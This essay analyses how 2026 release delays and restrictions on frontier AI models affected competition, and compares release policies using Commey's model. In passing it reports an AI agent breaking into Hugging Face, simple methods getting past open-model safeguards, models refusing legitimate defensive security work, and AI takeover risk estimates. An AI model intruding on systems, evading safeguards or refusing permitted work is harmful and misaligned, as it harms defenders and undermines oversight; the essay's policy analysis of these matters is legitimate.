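While a developer waits to release a model, its rivals keep selling theirs. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar complaint about the United States as a whole after the June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. He wrote that Trump's strategy was to win a race with China by favoring innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* added that the U.S. government could limit how fast American companies move while Chinese companies faced no such limit.

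If a restricted company loses its position to a rival during a delay, the loss supports the objection to delay only if it lasts after the delay ends. People who warn about such losses may mean the loss of a technical lead, a share of users, or influence over the safeguards that other developers adopt. A delay can affect one of these without affecting the others.

### A technical lead

A developer that cannot sell a finished model can usually still use it, for example to write code for the next one. Delay therefore threatens a technical lead mainly by reducing the income that pays for the next model. The June order against Fable 5 was unusual because it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

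Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in a June essay quoted by Willison (2026) that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. If it lasts four months, a 19-day suspension takes up about a sixth of it.

Anthropic's loss was probably small. Fable 5 later made up about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's tools, according to Hammond (2026) in the *Financial Times* article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The company's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May. At those rates, 19 days without the model would cost about $270 million, or less if customers bought other Anthropic models in the meantime. The loss may have been larger, because Hammond also reports that the restriction was the main reason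 Anthropic's growth slowed in June. Growth recovered, and revenue was running at $65 billion a year by July.

A lost lead would be harder to regain if being ahead helped a company get further ahead. Google's search results improved as more people used them, which attracted still more people. AI may not work this way. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, the data that would improve a model sits on customers' servers, and contracts usually bar the developer from training on it. Models also go out of date quickly. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that the leading developers had been on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging". At that pace, a company that falls behind can regain the lead within months.

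Restricting access can also protect a developer's lead, since keeping a model's weights private denies rivals a copy. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander points out that people who download a model can use it but cannot build a better one without a frontier company's resources. Publishing the weights gives rivals the model's current capability but only limited help in developing more capable models.

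However, closed weights have not stopped rivals from catching up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in cyber capabilities had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured in 2025, although the best American models stayed closed throughout. One possible route is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Anthropic had earlier reported that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ball, however, doesn't think distillation explains how good K3 is. If Kratsios is right, hosted access also helps rivals catch up, and the June suspension closed that route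 for 19 days.

### What customers did during the June suspension

The corporate card company Ramp tracks which AI companies American businesses pay. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, the month of the suspension. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports 43.5% for July, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports 43.8% for August. So Anthropic did not lose American customers overall. But these figures don't capture temporary switching, since a business that kept its subscription counts as a customer even if its programmers spent three weeks using something else.

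Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many companies' models, is more sensitive. It is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, calculated weekly shares for eight model developers from OpenRouter's data. The table shows some of these shares and the combined share of the five Chinese developers.

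| Week | Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | Five Chinese developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| June 9–15, launch and suspension | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The post concludes that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the 3.1 points that Anthropic lost after its launch week. The table gives little support for that. The combined share of Chinese models fell slightly, so GLM-5.2 seems to have taken most of its share from other Chinese models. Some of its users had moved from its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which already handled about 2% of traffic in early June but is missing from the weekly table. GLM-5.2 also came out four days after the suspension at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would have attracted users even without the suspension.

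Launch week is an unusually high baseline for Anthropic too. Compared with the week before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points, about 8% of its earlier share, while its traffic rose by more than a fifth because the whole marketplace was growing. In the developer's example, a loss of that proportion made even a short wait a mistake, but only if the loss was permanent.

*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), from the card company Slash, reports that Slash's index of AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 48% in June to 68% in July. Among software companies and startups, the proportion paying both Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 27% to 15% over the same period. This is what one would expect if some companies took out a second subscription during the suspension and dropped it afterwards,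 but the sample is too small to prove it, since a few big customers can move the totals.

OpenAI's experience was similar. GPT-5.6 reached the public after a short restriction, and Hammond reports that the launch helped raise OpenAI's revenue by 35% in the quarter to date.

### The growth of Chinese open-weight models

The rise of Chinese models came before the American restrictions that some accounts credit for it. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight developers already had more than half of the traffic it tracked by mid-April, two months before the suspension. Forkast reported in July that Chinese models handled 46% of the tokens on OpenRouter and American ones 36%, and described businesses as routing around the restrictions. The two counts cover different sets of models, so the lower figure in July doesn't show a decline.

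Ramp's figures also show steady growth in the share of AI-buying businesses that use platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models. The share was 4.5% in January, 5.8% in June, 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August, a rise of roughly a quarter of a percentage point a month both before and after the restrictions. In June, 96% of the businesses on these platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were adding cheap models for some tasks while keeping the American ones.

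OpenRouter's usage data overstates the position of Chinese models because its users are developers who shop around. *Open vs. closed models*, from the asset manager Vontobel, cites an academic estimate that closed models still process about 80% of tokens worldwide. It adds that even on OpenRouter, open-weight models account for most of the tokens but little of the spending.

Users come and go quickly in this market even without government intervention, so a shift of one or two points over three weeks is ordinary. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Anthropic quadrupled its share of American businesses in the year to April. Tunguz (2025), an investor summarizing OpenRouter's data, found that most models lose 60 to 70% of their users within a month.

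Users of tools built around a model may be harder to win back. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved in large numbers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, between late 2025 and early 2026, often from GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Competitors have since struggled to reduce its lead, despite complaints about its cost. If a restriction had kept Claude Code off the market that winter, another company might hold that position now. A delay of a few months matters much more while customers are choosing their first tool of a new kind than after they have chosen one. The June suspension, which began three days after Fable 5 went on sale, came too early for companies to have built much around the model.

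### Customers abroad

The June order named foreign nationals, and its effects on customers outside the United States may last longer. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, describes the cut-off as a step towards making such interruptions normal. It recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of an American executive order. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for European control over AI from politicians as far apart as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. The European Union had to negotiate with the White House to regain access, which even its cybersecurity agency had lost, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). In Hong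 Kong, Shen's *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026) describes an opening for Chinese companies that want to expand overseas.

Ramp's data covers American businesses, and OpenRouter's totals do not separate customers by country, so neither can show whether European buyers changed their plans. A European ministry that decides to buy only from suppliers the US government cannot restrict may not act on the decision for a year or more, and may then keep to it for many years. Governments could also fund their own models. But the suspension lasted only about three weeks, and anger at a foreign supplier often fades when the local alternative is worse. The Decoder reports that European experts agreed the order was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next.

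The distrust comes from how the restriction worked as much as from how long it lasted. A European company that loses a model it already uses because of a foreign government's decision learns that this could happen again, whereas a three-month wait for a new American model only delays it. Customers abroad now have a reason to see the power to cut users off as a risk, though defenders of hosted access count it as an advantage because it makes release reversible. A restriction imposed before launch and applied to everyone alike would give these customers less reason to leave.

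### Influence over safeguards

The third position is the ability to shape how other developers handle dangerous models. Stout, a critic of export controls, thinks the greater long-term danger for the United States is that companies around the world will build on Chinese chips and software. Chinese firms would then decide much of how those systems work, and replacing them would cost far more than sending requests to a different model. Stout cites a study which found that American export rules from 2007 reduced China's imports of the controlled goods at first, but also caused a lasting shift by leading the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. Those rules covered physical goods, though, and withholding an AI model does less to push rivals to build their own, because they were already doing so.

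An announcement in August suggested that restricting access can also spread safeguards. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got the model first. Baptista and Chen noted that Z.ai's wording echoed Anthropic's scheme for giving a few partners access to Mythos. They quoted an analyst who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

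This influence was limited, since Z.ai copied the staged release but then published the weights anyway. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic based its September warning about GLM-5.3 on the fact that anyone can download and modify the model. Anthropic sells a closed alternative, which is a reason to be wary of its warning, but Z.ai had itself said that the model was dangerous enough to delay. The two companies disagreed about whether two weeks was long enough.

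### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

The public argument over competition peaked in late July, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, and by August it had more than 200 signatories.

The signatories urge Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They argue that customers who can download a model do not depend on one supplier, and that organizations can use cheap models for ordinary tasks instead of paying frontier prices for everything. They concede that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Many of the signatories would profit from open models.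 Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they earn most of their AI income from closed models.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused it of wanting to outlaw its competition. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies but do nothing about misuse, because the criminals who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

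Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for war or repression. He wrote that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the model's weights, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. He therefore wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China and act against large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, at least in biology, where he fears an attacker could quickly make a virus that would take years to defend against.

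He separates two arguments that people often combine. Restricting the public's access to American models does little to keep the United States ahead of China, and controls on chips matter more. To prevent misuse, testing what each model can do is more useful than a rule about the country it comes from. Amodei acknowledges that tests would work only if China also took part. If it refused, American developers would bear the delay alone, and Sacks's complaint would apply.

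Sacks also makes a competitive argument in the opposite direction. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports his concern that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Such a delay also favors large developers over small ones, and the change could be permanent if the small ones close.

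### Whether open models reduce investment

Ball's argument against open weights concerns the same few months of profit as his argument against delay. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduces, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage spending on the next generation. In his view, if a free model soon matches every expensive one, investors will stop funding expensive ones and eventually only governments will. Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, explains that Ball distinguishes how fast people adopt AI from how fast the best models improve. Ball thinks open models are about as good as closed ones for adoption but bad for improvement.

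Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that solving real problems with existing models is also progress. Stout answered the claim about investment with the example of Linux, a free operating system that copied much of what Windows did. Companies then made money from phones and cloud services built on it. Stout argues that free models are no threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers stop, the best models weren't worth the price. In *Open-source communism*, continuouswritting expects American companies to compete on tools and integrations instead of on the model alone.

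Stout's second point overlooks that an invention can be worth far more than it cost and still lose money for the inventor if others can copy it cheaply, which is the usual reason for having patents. So Ball can consistently believe both that frontier models are valuable and that free copies will stop companies from building them. Whether this is happening is a financial question.

So far the pressure on prices has come mostly from the developers. Ramp found that the effective price of a million tokens fell 41% between March and its September letter, as OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices and customers chose their cheaper models. Businesses bought relatively little of Fable 5, the best model available, mainly because it was expensive, and Anthropic's Opus 5 soon overtook it. According to Ramp, open-weight and Chinese models do not seem to be driving these trends. Investors still seem interested.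 Hammond reports that they expected Anthropic's stock market listing to value it at $2 trillion or more, although one venture capitalist had called the June restrictions "hugely bearish". Ball's long-term prediction could still come true, but the 2026 data don't show it.

If he is right, withholding weights would speed up the development of new models, and publishing them would slow it down. Someone who fears rapid progress towards superintelligence would then have a reason to favor open weights, and someone who wants cures sooner would have a reason to keep the best models closed for a while.

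### When every delay looks too costly

Even a small shift can make waiting seem impossible if each side treats the other's gain as its own loss. Suppose two developers each have a risky model. Each developer that waits to test its model makes both safer, which is worth 2 to each. If both wait, each gains 4. If only one waits, it also loses customers worth 3, who go to its rival, so it ends at −1 and its rival at 5. Each does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both release and end at 0.

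If most of the customers instead come back, a developer that waits alone loses only 1 and ends at 1, which is better than releasing. Each developer then does better by waiting whatever the other does, so they no longer race. The two cases differ only in the size of the lasting loss, and the models and their dangers are the same in both.

Companies and officials who overstate how much a delay helps competitors can create an unnecessary race. Forkast linked the popularity of Chinese models to the American restrictions, but their rise had begun months earlier, and Anthropic's business recovered within weeks. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which suggests that Chinese companies will sometimes wait. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a race is unnecessary, at least when delays last a few weeks and customers can easily switch back.

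It applies much less to a restriction that lasts a year. In that time, a developer might miss the period when businesses choose their first tool of a new kind, as they did with programming assistants, or a foreign government might finish building the substitute it had begun to plan. Losses like these could be close to the 3 in the example, and a government that wants developers to wait a year would have to get their competitors to wait too.

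## Which users a restriction delays, and how the policies compare

A restriction delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. Government hackers may steal the weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers or download a foreign model. Technicians at a small hospital may be able to do none of these, in which case withholding the model delays the hospital more than the hackers. Commey built his 2026 model of release policy around this difference. He adds up the effects of each of four policies on society as a whole and allows each policy to have its own irreversible loss.

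### Three groups and four policies

Commey assumes that a laboratory has finished training a dual-use model, and that three groups might use it. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Casual attackers use whatever is easy to get and look no further. Defenders are the many people who maintain software and networks. The laboratory chooses one of four policies:

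- controlled access, in which it keeps the weights and serves the model itself
- a head start, in which selected defenders get the model at once and the laboratory publishes the weights after a fixed period
- open weights with safeguards, such as trained-in refusals, published immediately
- open weights with almost no safeguards, published immediately

At Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, sophisticated attackers wait about 13 months on average for a substitute while the laboratory withholds the weights. Defenders, at 0.70 a year, wait about 17 months. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add, so each new route shortens the group's average wait.

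For each policy, Commey adds up the yearly benefits of access, then subtracts the yearly harm and a one-time loss. Harm increases with attackers' capability lead over defenders and with casual misuse. Effects a year away count about 70% as much as effects today. In his arbitrary units, the yearly benefits of access are 0.08 under controlled access and 0.34 under open weights with safeguards. The one-time loss is zero for controlled access, 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for open weights without them. The loss from publishing with safeguards therefore equals a little over a year of that policy's benefits.

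Commey's model leaves out the option value calculated in the two-period example because nobody in the model learns anything about the danger while the laboratory waits. In the model, waiting helps only by holding attackers back and giving defenders time to prepare.

### Who has the capability for longer

Commey first works out how long each group has the capability while the laboratory withholds the weights. If λ is the group's rate and ρ is the discount rate (0.35 a year), the discounted time is

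λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With the starting figures, attackers have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. Restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. It still delays both groups, so this difference alone doesn't show that restriction is a mistake.

To find what a release would add, he multiplies e^(−λ*t*), the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years, by *q*, what the capability is worth to the group. Publishing at the start therefore adds

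*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to what the group can expect to have at that date. The table applies this after one year to the starting figures and to two cases that Commey uses to show its limits.

| Case | Attackers: rate, *q* | Defenders: rate, *q* | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.95, 1.10 | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes easily | 0.2, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
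| The model is far more useful for attack | 2, 5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the last case, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but a release still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them. Casual attackers find substitutes at a rate near zero, so a release gives them almost all of the model's capability.

### When publishing becomes the better choice

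If attackers find substitutes quickly enough, withholding the model achieves little against them and publishing may become better. Commey finds the turning point in a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability. Take the net loss from publishing if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and divide it by all the harm they would do with the capability. Call the result θ. Publishing is better than controlled access once the attackers' rate exceeds

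ρθ / (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.5, the turning point is a rate of 0.35 a year, or an average wait of almost three years. If θ is 0.8, it is 1.4 a year, or about nine months. When casual attackers would do enough harm, or the one-time loss is large enough, θ reaches 1 and publishing is not justified however quickly attackers find a substitute. When the benefits are large enough, θ falls to zero or below, and publishing is better even if attackers have no other route. The turning point also falls if many independent defenders protect more software than a few selected ones can.

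The extreme case is a hostile government that already has an equally capable model. Withholding this one does not hinder that government, so the comparison is between yearly gains and a one-time loss. With the starting figures, open weights with safeguards add 0.26 a year in benefits and 0.21 in casual misuse, and the one-time loss is equivalent to 0.13 a year. Publishing is therefore better if it lets defenders prevent more than about 0.08 a year of harm. On Commey's assumptions they would prevent about 0.38, well above that threshold. But that figure depends on his guess that wide access makes defenders much more effective, which he has no data to support.

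### How often a head start works

If defenders with early access put protections in place at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are public is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey works a case in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4) and the head start lasts a year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second is 98.9%, so the head start succeeds 11% of the time. Even a permanent one would succeed only one time in nine, because the attackers are so much faster. With his starting figures, where defenders need about five months and attackers more than a year, a head start of 1.72 years succeeds 72% of the time.

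Real head starts have been much shorter than that. Z.ai kept back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks (see *Competitive positions that change during a delay*). According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, so some defenders could benefit before the weights were public. At Commey's starting rates, two weeks would be enough about 9% of the time.

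Anthropic gave partners in its Glasswing program a longer head start, from April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, until August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. In that time they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That is the best evidence so far that a head start produces results. But the 10,000 are vulnerabilities found, whereas Commey's formula counts protections in place.

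Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, show how much that distinction matters. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before the updates reach users. The team had GLM-5.3 work backwards from these fixes to the flaws they repair. The model built attacks on six recent Firefox releases that could read files on a user's computer if the user only opened a web page, and one attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A fix can therefore help attackers until users install it, and a program that produces thousands of fixes creates thousands of these openings. Commey's model omits this effect, so it probably overstates the benefit of head starts for software whose updates arrive slowly.

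### How the four policies rank

With the starting figures, a head start of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.07, nearly tied with open weights with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scores −1.46 and open weights without safeguards −1.96. All four scores are negative because harm exceeds benefits under every policy. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, since he allowed no head start longer than two years.

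The near tie depends on his assumption that controlled access carries no one-time loss. Under his formulas, if that loss is above about 0.11, less than a third of the loss he assigns to open weights with safeguards, immediate publication with safeguards is better than a head start of any length. This supports the strong form of the objection from delay, at least for a model of moderate danger, because a fairly small irreversible loss from restriction changes the ranking.

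If open weights with safeguards carried a one-time loss above about 0.73 instead of 0.38, controlled access would again beat publishing them immediately. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily cause a loss above that level. Commey takes the loss as given and doesn't try to value catastrophes, so a regulator who follows Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle will have ranked the policies before using the formulas.

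Commey tested how much the result depends on his starting figures by trying 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs within ranges he chose. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of the combinations, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights without safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on his choice of ranges and are not probabilities that each policy is best. When he narrowed the ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. When he widened them, its share rose to 32.3%, almost level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4%.

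The breakdown by input is more useful than the totals. The table shows how often controlled access was the best policy when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range and the other twelve varied.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from casual attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time loss from controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
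| Attackers' speed in finding substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The comparison between the policies depends most on how much harm casual attackers would do, and restriction delays that group longest. It depends much less on how soon sophisticated attackers get similar capabilities, which is the focus of most of the argument about Chinese models. A laboratory that defends publishing a model by pointing out that foreign spies already have something similar is therefore answering the smaller part of the case against publication.

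Commey also assumed that open weights always bring more benefit than controlled access, except when he set all the differences to zero. OpenAI, which argues that its free hosted services spread the benefits widely, would dispute that ranking. His approach also can't correct for the laboratory's own interests. He notes that a company earns subscription revenue from controlled access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, while another company may publish its weights to weaken a competitor and leave strangers to bear the harm from misuse.

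None of the inputs was measured. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would need, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release, and how often providers block legitimate defensive work. There is some evidence on how long it takes to find substitutes and how often legitimate defensive work is blocked.

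### How soon open models catch up

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best measurements for hacking. The institute set models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. The second test was a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. The institute relies more on the first test because the second uses only a few networks.

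Models four to seven months apart can differ greatly in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. In July the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But K3 finished the network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended company if someone gave it a way in.

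Later measurements also found open-weight models months behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so open-weight models may be further behind those that laboratories have not released.

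These figures suggest that the rate Commey assumes for attackers, 0.95 a year, is too low. If attackers only waited for the next open model, a wait of four to seven months would correspond to a rate of 1.7 to 3 a year. A head start would then succeed at most 45 to 59% of the time, even with the fairly quick defenders he assumes.

However, a new open-weight model reaches defenders on the same day as attackers. Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, which he names as a limitation. A short lag therefore raises both groups' substitution rates and is weak evidence of which group is faster. Sophisticated attackers are faster only if they have additional routes, such as theft, or can run a model that defenders can't. The second is plausible for the largest models, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3, but less plausible for smaller or cheaper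 ones. The British institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on its simulated network cost $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lag also varies by subject, and the institute warns that its results for hacking don't carry over to other abilities.

### Defenders whom hosted models refuse

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took thousands of actions over a weekend. To find out what it had done, Hugging Face's staff gave the attack records to leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this took hours instead of the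 usual days, and that the records and stolen credentials stayed inside the company during this analysis.

The restriction here, a filter on a hosted model, delayed the defender but not the attacker. Commey recounts that OpenAI later found the attacker was mainly one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. No rule about public access would have stopped it, nor would publishing more weights. The delay to Hugging Face was short because a good open-weight model had come out the month before and the company had the skill and hardware to run it. A hospital in the same position might have had neither the skill nor the hardware.

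Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a model ready to run before an attack. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a provider lifts the filter for responders whose identity it has already checked and records what they do. Either remedy would have met Hugging Face's need without public weights, although the first requires somebody to give defenders a copy of the model.

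*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) has the only sizable count of how often AI models refuse legitimate security work. It covers 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional hackers. Every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software, but none to read through logs. Models refused 21.8% of requests that stated the work was authorized, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Criminals often make the same claim, so a model may treat it as a trick.

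The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Campbell and colleagues counted vague or watered-down answers as refusals, so the figures may overstate how often a student got no help at all. Some of the lost help was also easy to recover, since refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed the claim of authorization from the same requests. A person can reword a refused request in a minute, but an automated defense may stop. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) reports that Alex Levinson, who co-wrote the study, has seen tighter restrictions in more recent competitions but hasn't repeated the test.

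Refusals obstruct attackers too, and the effects would cancel out if everyone used the same filtered models. How well filters hold depends on who controls the weights. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against guarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, but the British institute also found weak safeguards in an earlier open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few more requests. Commey initially assumes that safeguards on open weights deter 62% of casual misuse. These tests suggest a much lower figure, at least for users willing to repeat a request, and a lower figure would favor controlled access or a head start.

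Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's point holds best for software that one company updates for everybody, while Papadatos's holds for hospitals and similar organizations that patch slowly, which are also the defenders least able to use a downloaded model.

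### Deaths from an open model that helps make weapons

Casual attackers could do the most harm in biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the LessWrong post cited in earlier sections, estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. Covid killed about 30 million people, and the author thinks such models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year.

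Thirty million times 0.1% is 30,000, so the estimate requires either a chance of about 0.33% or pandemics deadlier than Covid. The author says the worst cases dominate the total, which could make up the difference, but doesn't show the calculation. One reader thought 0.1% too low. Another pointed out that terrorists have seldom tried to kill as many people as they could. The author agrees that there are few potential bioterrorists and considers their number the largest uncertainty.

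The figure also compares a world where developers have published models of this kind with one where nobody has and hosted models have good protections, so it describes the first such release better than any later one. If a comparable open model would appear five months later anyway, withholding the first prevents about 42,000 deaths, not 100,000. If one is already public, withholding another prevents few deaths. Judging by the biology test that OpenAI used, gpt-oss-120b was roughly in this second situation in 2025.

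Even so, a hundredth of the estimate would exceed the roughly 10 deaths in 30 days that *Lives lost while a beneficial technology is delayed* attributed to withholding one model's weights while hosted access stays open.

### Why the author would still accept the release

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates the yearly damage from release at $100 billion to $1 trillion, valuing a life at $1 million to $10 million. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to make the world economy 0.1% to 1% larger than hosted access alone would, and the author doubts that it would. The author would therefore judge release harmful if its only benefits were the ones that the objection from delay counts, faster medicine and economic growth, and the paper does not defend release on those grounds.

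The argument for accepting it concerns a larger danger, that AI systems might escape human control. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, which is about 1.6 billion people. Open weights could lower that danger by letting researchers outside the companies examine and retrain capable models, and by letting the public see sooner what AI can do.

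With stakes that large, a year of open release that causes 100,000 deaths would prevent as many if it cut the expected deaths from AI by one part in 16,000. Nobody could measure an effect that small. If release instead raised expected deaths by the same fraction, its death toll would double to 200,000. The argument therefore depends entirely on whether open release raises or lowers the expected deaths from AI.

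Readers of the post gave reasons to doubt that it goes the right way. One had looked for safety research using the full DeepSeek R1 and V3 models and found almost none, because researchers preferred much smaller models that reached dangerous abilities later. Another feared that countries unable to build a frontier model, such as North Korea, could adapt one published by others. The author replied to the first that researchers did use somewhat larger models and would use more of them, but saw a substantial chance of further open models "basically not mattering".

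The author also concedes that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models, which considerably weakens the case for publishing. Supervised access on a developer's premises would provide much of the benefit without giving the weights to amateurs. It would do less to inform the public, but a model can be demonstrated without being available to download.

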